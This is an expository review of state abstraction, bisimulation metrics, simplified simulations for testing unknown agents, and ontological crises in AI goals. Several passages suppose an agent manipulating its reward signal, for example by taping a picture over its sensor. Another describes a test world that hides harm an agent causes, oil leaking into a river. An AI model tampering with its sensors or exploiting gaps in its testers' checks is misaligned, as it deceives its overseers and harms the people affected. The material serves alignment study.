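In their proof of this second bound, they mistakenly claim that the action values of merged states differ by at most ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ). For the two pumps above, with a shared failed state, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this limit would be 0.028, but the values differ by 0.089. They overlook that two states can lead to the same group with almost the same probability but to members of it with different values.

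The bound itself is correct, and a different argument gives a smaller one. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measures the two kinds of error separately. Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward within a group, and let ε_P be the largest difference in transition probabilities, added up over all groups. Values in the merged model lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so replacing one member's transitions by the group's average changes the expected value of the next step by at most ε_P/(2(1 − γ)). The error at each step of planning is then at most

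δ = ε_R + γε_P/(2(1 − γ)),

and the last two steps of the earlier proof give a total loss of at most 2δ/(1 − γ)². The number of states no longer appears directly. The cube of the horizon remains, however, because a wrong transition can put a whole future at stake.

Treating rewards and transitions separately can also overstate the problem because, as the same paper notes, the two errors may cancel. A state that earns slightly less now but is slightly more likely to lead somewhere good can have the same action values as its neighbour.

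The actual loss is often far smaller than the maximum these guarantees allow. Abel and colleagues tested the first type of grouping on five small tasks with a discount factor of 0.95, for which the first bound is 800ε and the highest possible value is 20. In a task where a taxi has to deliver passengers, an ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without lowering the value, while the bound allowed a loss of 16 to 20. How much harm a given ε does depends on the task. With a larger ε, the taxi's performance dropped sharply because the merged states had lost information it needed to complete a delivery, and it earned nothing without one. In a randomly generated process with 100 states, performance declined smoothly because many different policies were nearly optimal.

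Forming the groups is also difficult, because state A may be within ε of state B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are more than ε apart. Closeness alone therefore doesn't determine the groups, and the result can depend on the order in which an algorithm considers the states. To avoid this, Abel describes rounding every optimal action value up to a multiple of some width d and merging the states whose rounded values all agree. The loss is then at most 2d/(1 − γ)². But two states on either side of a rounding boundary stay separate, no matter how close their values are.

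### Measuring how far apart two states are

Bisimulation metrics replace the yes-or-no question of whether two states are bisimilar with a distance. For each action, we add the difference in immediate reward to γ times the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one state's distribution over next states into the other's. The distance between the two states is the largest of these totals over all actions. The definition is recursive, because the same metric measures how far probability moves between next states, but we can compute it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the rule repeatedly. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and the optimal values of any two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

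In the original pump problem, with free repairs, a healthy pump is at distance 9.17 from a failed one, which is the whole of its value. Let x be the distance between a healthy pump and a cracked one. The two respond identically to a repair, so only running them matters. After a run, the healthy pump is healthy with probability 0.9 and cracked with probability 0.1, while the cracked pump is cracked or failed with probability 0.5 each. The cheapest way to turn the first distribution into the second is to move 0.4 from healthy to cracked and 0.5 from healthy to failed. So

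x = 0.9 × (0.4x + 0.5 × 9.17),

which gives x = 6.45. The optimal values of the two pumps differ by only 0.92, because an agent that can see a crack can repair it for the price of one step's delay. The metric is so much larger because it takes the worst action at every step, as if the agent might go on running a cracked pump. This caution suits a designer who doesn't know what policy the agent will follow. For an agent that will act well, the metric can forbid useful mergers.

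Computing these distances is impractical for large or continuous sets of states. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) shows that we can bound them without computing them. If a learned model makes small errors in predicting rewards and next states one step ahead, the average distance between a state and its coarse counterpart is also small. The distance can still be large for a rare but dangerous state. If only one pump in a thousand had a crack, a model that treated all pumps as healthy would have a tiny average error, but it would be just as wrong about the cracked pump as if cracks were common.

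## A simulated world for testing an unknown agent

So far, the coarse model has belonged to the agent that makes the choices, but it can also belong to someone who wants to test an agent before trusting it with a real pump. The tester builds a simulated world, lets the agent act in it and watches what happens. Accurate simulations take a lot of computation, so Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, ask how far a tester can simplify a simulation without knowing the agent's goals, design or abilities. For example, a robot's test world doesn't need quantum physics if quantum effects never make a difference to the robot. Their standard is that no agent, however capable, could tell the simplified world from the full one. The title refers to the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, in which a computer sends a brain all the signals that a body would have sent it.

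### What an agent could notice

An interface is the set of probabilities of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. An outcome is what the agent receives at one step, such as a camera image. Rosas and colleagues consider only interfaces in which outcomes don't depend on the agent's future actions. If two simulated worlds have the same interface, no experiment can distinguish them, whatever the agent wants and however it chooses its actions.

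A transducer is a machine with memory that produces an interface. It has a set of memory states, a probability for starting in each, and a table that gives, for every state and action, the probability of each combination of outcome and next state. Every interface of this kind has at least one transducer, because a machine could store the whole history. Rosas and colleagues compare such a machine to Funes, a character in a Borges story who can't forget anything. The tester needs to find a smaller transducer.

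### Two cracks that no experiment separates

In the previous section, bisimulation could merge a left and a right crack that had the same effects on the pump. In a simulated world where the agent sees only whether the pump still works, this reduces four states to three (healthy, cracked and failed). Each combination of outcome and next group of states has the same probability from either crack. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging such states leaves the interface unchanged, so the agent cannot tell the cracks apart through any series of runs and repairs.

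A third action might let the agent open a panel on the left side of the pump. Opening it would reveal a left crack but not a right one, so the tester would have to keep the two states separate, even if the agent under test never opened the panel.

Two states can be safely merged only if they give the same chance of each combination of outcome and next group. Matching the two separately is not enough. Suppose running a cracked pump lights a red or a green lamp, each half the time. The next run destroys the pump after red if the crack is on the left, and after green if it is on the right. Both cracks give the same chance of each colour and the same chance that the next run destroys the pump. But an agent that sees red and then finds that the pump survives the next run can infer that the crack is on the right and that green is the danger sign. A model that merged the cracks would lose this connection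 between colour and danger. One definition of bisimulation in *AI in a vat* compares outcomes and next groups separately, so it would wrongly allow the merger. The paper's definition of a reduction avoids the mistake by comparing the next groups after each outcome.

### From hidden states to forecasts

The three-state simulator keeps track of something the agent can't see, namely whether the pump is cracked. A tester who wants to know what an agent could learn can replace the states of the world with belief states, which are the probabilities an ideal observer would give those states after seeing the same history. Let c be the observer's probability that a working pump is cracked. If the pump survives another run, Bayes' rule gives

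new c = (0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.5c)/(1 − 0.5c).

A repair returns c to zero. Since the old belief, the action and the outcome determine the new belief, beliefs can serve as the memory of a transducer, which draws each outcome from the observer's forecast. Rosas and colleagues show that the interface stays the same if the observer starts with the correct probabilities. For a pump that still works, the beliefs are:

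| Runs since last repair | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crack | 0 | 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.172 | 0.1996 |
| Chance that the next run fails | 0 | 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.0998 |

Different beliefs can lead to the same forecasts. If the tester had kept the two cracks separate, a 10% chance of a left crack and a 10% chance of a right crack would be different beliefs, but they would give the same forecasts without the panel or the lamps. The last step is to merge all histories that give the same forecasts for every course of action. Each group of merged histories is a predictive state, and the machine that uses these states as its memory is the ε-transducer, which *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) introduced. The pump has one predictive state for each number of runs since the last repair, and one for when it has failed.

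Rosas and colleagues prove that this model is canonical. If a world model's states contain no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides, merging its equivalent states always produces the ε-transducer. Two testers who begin with different hidden variables therefore end up with the same predictive states. No smaller model of this kind has the same interface. The predictive states also mark the limit of what any agent could learn through the interface, so a tester can look for them inside an agent.

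The smallest model of this kind can still be very large. The pump's hidden-state model has only three states, but the pump has infinitely many predictive states because its chance of failure rises a little with every run and never reaches 0.1. Beyond ten runs, the states' chances of failure differ by less than 0.0003. Merging those states would be harmless for most tests, but it would change the interface slightly. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate models to future work.

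When a simulated world must work for every possible agent, it is also easy to merge too many states. In an example from the same paper, a robot handles a pack of 13 cards and sees only the colour of the top one. It can move that card to the bottom or shuffle the pack. The pack has about 6 billion possible orders, but Rosas and colleagues suggest that it is enough to count the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. The counts give the right forecast for the next colour until the robot has seen the whole pack. After that the colours repeat, and an agent that remembers their order can predict each one. A model that no agent could tell from the real pack must therefore store the order of the colours, which takes up to about 16,000 states, still far fewer than 6 billion.

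### Fewer states with negative weights

Bisimulation merges states with identical forecasts, but it can't simplify further when one state's forecasts are a combination of other states' forecasts. For example, a box has two drawers. Pressing a button loads the box in one of four equally likely ways, and a display shows which. Opening a drawer shows whether it contains a coin, and then the whole box empties.

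| Load | Chance of a coin in the left drawer | Chance of a coin in the right drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so bisimulation merges no states. But the last row equals the second plus the third minus the first, so a model can drop the "both" state and represent it with weights of 1 on "left only", 1 on "right only" and −1 on "neither". These weights give the correct chance of a coin in each drawer. They add up to 1, as probabilities do, but one is negative, so they are called quasi-probabilities.

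Three states with ordinary probabilities would not be enough. A mixture of states can guarantee a coin in both drawers only if every state in the mixture guarantees it. The same argument applies to the other three loads, so each of the four loads needs its own state.

Rosas and colleagues point out that standard linear algebra can always find the smallest quasi-probability version of a finite transducer, but they know of no general method for finding the smallest ordinary version. The difference in size can be unlimited, because some systems that a finite set of weights can describe have no ordinary hidden-state model with finitely many states, according to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009). In small cases the quasi-probability version can take more memory, since a computer needs less memory for one of four labels than for three weights. The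 smaller size matters more when the simulator has to store a whole list of probabilities anyway.

The tester can no longer say what state the simulated world is in, because the state "neither" can't be sampled with a probability of −1. Rosas and colleagues therefore call such models opaque. The test can still go ahead, because the model gives the chance of each outcome. A tester can also make the model less opaque by replacing the weights with forecasts. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) shows that a system needing k weights can always be described by the chances of success on k well-chosen experiments, known as core tests. For the box, two core tests could be finding a coin on the left and finding one on the right. Their probabilities have a clear meaning, but they still don't provide a history of what was in the box.

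### Tracing a failure back

After a bad outcome, a tester may want to know when the fault began. Suppose the agent runs a healthy pump three times and the pump fails on the third run. The chance that it cracks on the first run, survives the second and fails on the third is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The chance that it cracks on the second run and fails on the third is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. These sum to 0.07, so given the failure, the probability that the crack appeared on the second run is 0.045/0.07, or 0.64, and the probability that it appeared on the first is 0.36.

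Rosas and colleagues ask when a transducer can run backwards one step at a time, drawing each earlier state and outcome from the later state and the action in between. This works exactly when the agent's other actions give no further information about the earlier state. It works for a pack of cards if the only actions are moving the top card to the bottom or the bottom card to the top, because the present order and the last action determine the previous order. It doesn't work for the pump, because the agent's earlier actions give further information about the pump's earlier state. Suppose the pump is cracked after a run. If the agent had repaired it just before that run, it was certainly healthy when the run began. If the agent had already run it once since the repair, the probability that it was healthy is only 0.64. The tester can still trace the failure back, but needs the full record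 of actions.

### Small models and readable models

From these results, Rosas and colleagues conclude that efficiency and interpretability pull against each other, and that no single world model is best for every purpose. No one theorem states this trade-off. It follows from comparing what each kind of model can achieve:

| Model | Size for the pump | Size for the box | What the tester can read from it |
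|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states after bisimulation | 3 | 4 | A possible history of the world |
| Predictive states | Infinite | 4 | Everything an observer could know |
| Quasi-probabilities | 3 | 3 | The chances of outcomes |

The conflict doesn't always arise. The pump's three-state model is as small as possible and also perfectly readable, because no state's forecasts are a combination of the other states' forecasts. The results assume that the simplified world must reproduce the interface exactly, so a tester who can accept small errors has more options. The results also cover only the step from a detailed model to a simpler one. If the detailed model was wrong about real pumps, the simple one will be wrong in the same way, and an agent might notice.

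Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, try to make large models readable by splitting them into parts. In their example of a Mars rover, one module tracks the rover's position, another the weather, and a third the battery and internal temperature, which have to stay together because heating uses power and the battery's efficiency depends on temperature. Their method covers only networks in which influence between modules runs one way. A tester can then drop a module without affecting the others if none of them depends on it. For a daytime drive to a fixed point, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues keep only the navigation module, assuming that the sun easily recharges the battery. This simplification is reasonable for training a rover to navigate but riskier for testing an unknown agent, which might drive in a way that drains the battery.

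### Harm that never reaches the agent

Whether a simplified world preserves the agent's goal depends on what counts as an outcome. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, show what happens if outcomes include observations but not rewards. An agent walks up and down a corridor of five squares. It earns a reward for picking up a load at one end and another for putting it down at the other. It can see whether it is at either end but not whether it is carrying anything. Since the load never affects what the agent observes, a model built only to forecast observations merges "loaded" with "unloaded" on every square, and the ten states become five. The model's best approximation of the true rewards is half a reward at each end, regardless of the load. The best policy under those rewards is to go to one end and stay there. On the real task, this policy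 earned 0.6 on average, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for moving at random.

Baisero and Amato found that 8 of 63 test problems, most of them from a standard collection, had rewards that such a model could not reproduce. They solved six of the eight, and in five of those the model led to a worse policy. To remedy this, they make the model forecast expected rewards as well as observations.

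Rosas and colleagues allow the outcome to include the reward. Merged states then also have the same rewards, so the simplification preserves everything the agent is rewarded for.

But the tester may care about things the agent is not rewarded for. Suppose the pump has a fast and a slow setting, which earn the same reward and crack the pump equally often. The fast setting causes left cracks and the slow one right cracks. Left cracks leak oil into a river, which affects neither the agent's sensor readings nor its reward. Bisimulation merges the two kinds of crack, so the two settings become interchangeable in the simulated world. An agent that always uses the fast setting gets the same test results as one that never does, although only the first would pollute a real river. The simplification still fully meets its standard, because no agent could notice the difference. In Boyd and colleagues'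 terms, the river is a module on which nothing else depends, so a tester can remove it without disturbing the rest.

If the side of the crack were random, the tester could still count the average amount of oil for every crack, but here the agent's choice of setting determines the side. Coarse-graining would preserve information about the harm if the agent could discover it, such as by sending a camera to the river, because the two cracks would then lead to different outcomes. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies goals where the agent doesn't perceive the reward but can estimate it at any time through a possibly costly experiment.

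Otherwise the tester has to add the leak to the list of things the model must reproduce. The agent shouldn't observe the leak, because it could use it to work out where the crack is and behave differently from how it would with a real pump. Baisero and Amato's models hide rewards from the agent for a similar reason, and a tester could track oil in the same way. Once the model includes the leak, it again needs separate states for left and right cracks. The tester has to think of the leak before merging those states, because the merged model no longer contains the information needed to add it later.

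## A corridor with one more square: carrying a goal into a new model

A designer who gives a goal to an agent that keeps learning can't always prepare as the pump's tester can, because the agent may later adopt a model the designer has never seen. If that model lacks the states the goal refers to, the agent faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis, and it can't plan until it has translated the goal. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives a similar human example, a believer who loses faith in God and has to work out what to want without it.

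De Blanc tries out a translation method on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move one square left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has a utility of 1 and the others 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's intuition is that it should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. At a stretch, he could also accept the square next to the right end, but no other square.

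### Two models that simulate each other

Call the old squares 1 to 4 and the new ones a to e, from left to right. Each model has a transition matrix for each action, with a column for each current square and a row for each next square. The old model's two matrices, side by side, are:

| Next square | Left from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 | Right from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
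| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new matrices follow the same pattern with one more row and column. Moving left from a, b, c, d and e leads to a, a, b, c and d respectively, and moving right leads to b, c, d, e and e. Each model also has a sensor matrix, which gives the probability of each reading in each square. The reading is "left end" in squares 1 and a, "right end" in squares 4 and e, and "neither" everywhere else.

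The method looks for a translation map φ from the new squares to the old ones. To value a new square, the agent translates it into an old square and looks up the utility there. If φ is random, the agent takes the average:

new utility of a square = Σ φ(old square | new square) × old utility of that square.

This is the old utility composed with the map, written U∘φ. The goal is carried from the old model to the new one, but the map goes in the opposite direction.

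De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are identical apart from labels, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. To find such a map, he adds a second map ψ from old squares to new ones and looks for the pair that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. He writes ψ as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. To simulate a move in the new corridor, the agent translates its square with φ, makes the move in the old model and translates the result back with ψ.

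The old model has a transition matrix T(x) for each action x and a sensor matrix S, and the new model has T′(x) and S′. ψT(x)φ should be close to T′(x), and φT′(x)ψ should be close to T(x). The sensor readings should agree too, so Sφ should be close to S′, and S′ψ should be close to S.

The method measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, this is

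D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)).

It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. For matrices, the divergences of the columns are added up. The score to minimise is

Σ [D(T′(x)‖ψT(x)φ) + D(T(x)‖φT′(x)ψ)] + D(S′‖Sφ) + D(S‖S′ψ),

where the sum runs over the two actions. The formula printed in de Blanc's paper puts maps on both sides of the sensor matrices, as in ψSφ. That can't be right, because S produces one of three readings while ψ needs one of four squares. The version here follows the paper's prose.

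Every move in the corridor has only one possible result, so each column's divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability the simulation gives to the correct result. No pair of maps can score zero, because after a move to the left the agent is in one of three squares in the old model but one of four in the new one, and three squares can't represent four without error.

### The best of ten runs

De Blanc used hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the score. Different runs ended at different local optima. The best φ from ten runs was:

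| Old square | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reverse map sends 1 to a and 4 to e. It sends 2 to b with probability 0.715 and to c with probability 0.270, and it sends 3 to d with probability 0.715 and to c with probability 0.283.

The middle square, c, is split between 2 and 3 because the agent can reach it from either side. Moving right from b leads to c, and in the old model the matching move goes from 2 to 3. Moving left from d also leads to c, but the matching move goes from 3 to 2. So c has to stand for 3 in the first case and 2 in the second. If φ always translated c as 2, a simulated move left from c would end in 1, which ψ translates as a. The true result, b, would then have probability zero, making the score infinite.

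The printed figures give a score of about 6.88. A symmetric pair of maps, with c split evenly and each 0.715 replaced by 0.71, scores about 6.79, so the search came close to an optimum but did not reach it.

The goal of standing in square 4 translates into the bottom row of the table. Square e has a utility of 1 and the others 0, so the agent heads for the right end of the longer corridor, as de Blanc wanted.

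### Why the right end carries over and square 3 does not

The goal carries over even though no merging of the five squares into four groups is lumpable. Any such merging puts exactly two squares in the same group, and whichever two they are, a left or right move takes them to squares in different groups.

The sensor preserves the goal. In the old model, only square 4 gives the reading "right end", so if Sφ equals S′, the probability that φ translates a new square as 4 must equal the probability that the new square gives that reading, which is 1 for e and 0 for the rest. This holds however φ treats the other squares. The same argument covers any goal whose utility depends only on the current reading.

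Suppose the goal had instead been to stand in square 3. The same map gives utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so d becomes the best square and c is worth about half as much. It isn't clear that the designer wanted this. Square 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new corridor, d fits the first description and c the second. We can't tell from the old utility which one the designer meant, because both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor.

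Even the right end had a second description, "three steps from the left end", which now fits d. De Blanc thought this answer less plausible, and the sensor terms in his score count against it. So a goal carries over safely if all the descriptions of it that were equivalent in the old model still pick out the same states in the new one, or if the map preserves the description that the designer had in mind. The sensor reading happened to be the right description for the end square, but square 3 had no reading of its own.

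Whether the ambiguity does any harm depends on how the agent can move. An agent that could stop anywhere would stop in d, and would achieve nothing if the designer had meant c. In this corridor, though, the agent can stay put only by pushing against an end wall, so the best it can do for the translated goal is to move back and forth between c and d, with an average utility of 0.748 per step. It then spends half its time in each square, which is the most any policy can manage for either square in the long run. The agent's policy therefore happens to be optimal whether the designer meant c or d.

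Each round trip between the models would blur the goal more. If the agent returned to the four-square model and translated its goal back with ψ, square 3 would have a utility of 0.856 and square 2 would have 0.134. The right end would keep its utility of 1 however many round trips the agent made.

### What structure leaves out

The method maps the old model to the new one using only their structure, so it can't use the evidence that led the agent to switch. Suppose the agent learns that its old model of the corridor dates from before builders added a square at the right-hand end. Square 4 in the old model is then d in the new one, whatever the sensor shows. Evidence for a new model will often indicate how it relates to the old one, just as special relativity came with rules for combining velocities.

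Composition can also produce a goal with odd jumps in utility. If squares 1 to 4 had utilities of 1 to 4, the five new squares would get 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4, which seems reasonable. But suppose each old square turned out to consist of ten smaller ones. If the map gave each small square the utility of the old square containing it, the agent would see no benefit in moving right until it was about to cross into the next group. A designer could ask for the smoothest utility whose average over each group equals the old value, but that adds a preference for smoothness that the old utility doesn't contain.

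In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, commenters questioned the choice of Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if you swap P and Q. The score adds up simulations in both directions, so it doesn't depend on which model is the old one, and this makes the asymmetry less of a problem. Another commenter thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions about ontologies were open. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

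### Goals about observations

One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility over what the agent observes, since the set of possible observations doesn't change with the model. AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its environment from scratch, does this by maximising the reward signal it receives. De Blanc objects that designers care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

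Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utilities that depend on the whole history of actions and observations. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility of this kind. A designer could then ask for histories in which the agent, by its own count of moves, is two steps from the left end. The designer would still have to choose between the two descriptions of square 3, but openly and in advance. Even with a utility over histories, a new model can cause surprises. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop predicting observations after some point, and Wyeth and Hutter show that the agent's choices depend on whether it treats the missing remainder as its own death or as something it knows nothing about.

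De Blanc's own method is vulnerable to the manipulation he warns about. Suppose the new model lets the agent tape a picture of the right end over the sensor. In the old model, only square 4 gives that reading. To avoid an infinite score, φ must translate every taped state as square 4 with some positive probability. The agent would then assign some utility to looking at the picture from any square.

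### An agent that never gives up its ontology

Another reply is that the crisis would not occur. If an agent's prior probabilities and utility are defined over the same set of states, and it learns only by changing the probabilities of those states, its utility is always defined. The agent can become increasingly confused, or it can explain its observations in elaborate ways using the old terms.

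Suppose the agent's model of the corridor has only four squares but allows any move to fail with probability 0.01. Each time the agent walks the full length, it needs one more move than expected and concludes that a move failed. This does no harm if its goal is the right end, but if its goal is square 3, how much it values the middle square depends on how it got there. After two moves from the left end, it is 99% sure that it is in square 3, but after two moves from the right end, it gives square 3 a probability of only 1%. So the agent has avoided the crisis, but its goal no longer corresponds to any fixed place in the real corridor. By comparison, the map φ gives the middle square 0.496 from either side.

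People seem to do something similar with physics. They keep an everyday model of objects and people, along with the values attached to it, and use the equations only when they need a better prediction. They therefore don't have to say which movements of particles amount to pain.

### Scores carried between learned models

Later work has applied the same form of translation to models whose variables nobody chose by hand. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suppose that a person values a course of events by a weighted sum of its features. If a linear map turns an AI's features into the person's, the person's weights can be converted into weights on the AI's features. For example, if "mess" has a weight of −2 and equals broken vases plus half of spilled drinks, then broken vases get −2 and spilled drinks −1. They prove that if such a map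 also fits the person's beliefs about what they observe, the AI's features can express any values that the person's features could. Their work is theoretical, and they don't test whether such maps exist.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how well probes carry over between language models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. A probe is a simple score computed from a model's internal state that indicates, say, whether a text is true. To use one model's probe on another, they translated the second model's state into the first model's with a linear map and then applied the probe, just as U∘φ applies the utility U after the map φ. They fitted the maps to neutral text without labels for truth or sentiment. Across six ordered pairs of models and these two concepts, the carried probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the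 second model's own probe. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) compared two sizes of model and found that a probe trained on the smaller one was about as accurate on the larger one as a probe trained there.

Changing a model's behaviour was harder. Sadeghi and Becker carried over directions for pushing a model's state towards a concept, and these had 44–93% of the effect of the second model's own directions. In 11 of 12 cases, they retained less than the probes did. Part of this loss may come from the maps. Serving as a goal is also harder than recognising truth in ordinary text, because an agent pursuing a translated goal would seek out the states with the highest scores. Those states may be unlike any produced by the text used to fit the map, and neither experiment tested that.

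Some methods check or carry over something other than the goal. *TERRA* (2026) scores a map between two learned models by its worst error in predicting the next state and its worst error in reward. De Blanc's score can't include a reward term, because his new model has no rewards until the agent has chosen a map. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) maps one agent's internal states to another's so that the second agent's controller can act on what the first one perceives. This transfers the second agent's behaviour without specifying its goal.

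*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) avoids translating goals by keeping part of the ontology fixed. Its world model predicts reward using only a set of symbols within a larger learned state. The agent can adapt without further experience to any new reward defined over the same symbols. If "at the right end" were one of the symbols, the rest of the model could gain or lose squares without affecting that goal. A goal about square 3 would need its own symbol, and the designer would again have to decide what that symbol meant.

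The old model could also be treated as limited evidence about the goal. In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), Abram Demski asks what a learner should infer from a simple model that is useful but wrong in detail, and suggests that progress on this question would help with ontological crises. A capable learner that trains on unlimited examples from the simple model may copy its mistakes. Demski proposes that each example should shift the learner's odds only slightly, and that the total shift should have a limit. If the first example doubled the odds and each later one had half the weight of the one before, the odds could never rise more than fourfold. An agent that treated the old utility this way would lean towards d over c, but later evidence about what its designer had meant could still reverse that preference.

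## The diamond: finding what is valued inside a learned model

De Blanc's method starts from a complete table of each model's states and moves, which training a large neural network doesn't provide. The network may predict the world very well, but nobody has labelled which parts of it represent squares, pumps or people. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the parts of such a model that represent the things a goal refers to, and finding them again after the model changes.

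The standard example is an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The article *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, uses diamond because its definition looks exact. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The example assumes the agent has unlimited computing power, so the only remaining difficulty is telling it what to make.

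That difficulty has two parts. First, we may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus has six protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. Second, even if we knew exactly what diamonds are, we might not know which part of the agent's model represents them.

### Unknown physics and unknown code

The theoretical agent AIXI considers every program that could predict its sensor readings. One of those programs may contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in an arbitrary program. A designer can interpret only the program's output, such as predicted camera images. An agent with a goal about those images could again fool its own sensor, by showing its camera pictures of diamonds.

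A designer could instead fix the representation in advance. Suppose the designer knows only the physics of 1900 and allows only models made of classical atoms, each listed with its type and bonds. Counting diamonds is then easy in every model the agent can consider, but none of these models describes our universe. Once the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer. The agent that insisted on a four-square corridor made the same kind of mistake when it explained the extra square as a failed move.

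Arbital points out that such an agent behaves exactly like one that believes in quantum physics but doesn't care what happens in a quantum universe. If a universe has the same utility whatever the agent does, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every action, so it affects the agent's choices no more than a universe with probability zero.

Changes in representation would probably cause a real agent trouble before new physics did. A practical agent wouldn't model most things as atoms. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about what they are made of.

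Arbital lists several proposals, with a reason to doubt each:

| Proposal | Foreseen failure |
|---|---|
| Allow only models in a form we can read, such as networks of causes and effects | The simplest accurate network may just simulate some other program that we can't read |
| Search the model for a structure that fits a description of diamond | The designer has to guess how the model will represent carbon, and several structures may fit |
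| Look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds | Something other than diamonds may be the most probable cause |
| Ask the programmers when the meaning is unclear | The agent has to find the programmers in its new model, which raises the same problem |

The search for causes could fail if an advanced agent considers the possibility that it is living in a simulation. A distant civilisation that ran many copies of the agent could then make itself the most probable cause of everything the agent sees, including the pictures.

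Asking the programmers helps because some of the questions are about values, and learning more physics won't answer them. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so an agent that discovers neutrons has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this with asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have only some of the mental abilities we value in people. When several readings fit, de Blanc's map has the agent optimise for an average of them, but the Arbital article favours having it ask.

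One commenter on the article calls the problem an artefact of the toy example, because nobody seriously proposes to write a goal by hand in an agent's own ontology. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same learning mechanism after a change in its physics. This is a good objection to the table's second row, but it does not settle what the agent would learn, and a person's goals are hard to learn even in principle.

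### Valuing heat after physics explains it

Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake, and physicists then showed that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes two ways people could react. They could conclude that warmth doesn't really exist and that nothing they valued is left, or they could go on valuing warm things, now understood as things whose particles move quickly. The article recommends the second reaction as a default, so that when something people value turns out to consist of something else, they value that in the same way.

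In the corridor, this was the step of composing the old utility with a translation map. The default rule specifies how to use a map but doesn't provide one, and it is unclear when the old category covers several things. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fire, they would have to decide whether both still count.

It also matters what people are trying to rescue. Suppose they believed that heat is a fluid called caloric and that this fluid makes warmth good. Arbital suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and attaching it to moving particles. Looking for the nearest thing to caloric in the new physics, perhaps electricity, would preserve the mistake. The article leaves open how many of a person's explicit moral beliefs should be traced back to earlier feelings in this way. Belief in equal rights, for example, may have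 come partly from the belief that God created all souls equal.

An agent that stops caring about warmth is just as consistent as one that starts caring about moving particles. Arbital therefore presents the rule as a value judgement that should appeal to people who are still confused. Good reasoning alone would not give a very capable AI a reason to adopt the rule, so a designer who wants it has to build it in.

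### People value things they never observe

A person who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to see the friend smile. Happiness is a latent variable in the person's world model, which they infer from smiles and conversation but never observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that most human values depend on latent variables in people's own models, and that people care about the true values of these variables rather than their estimates of them.

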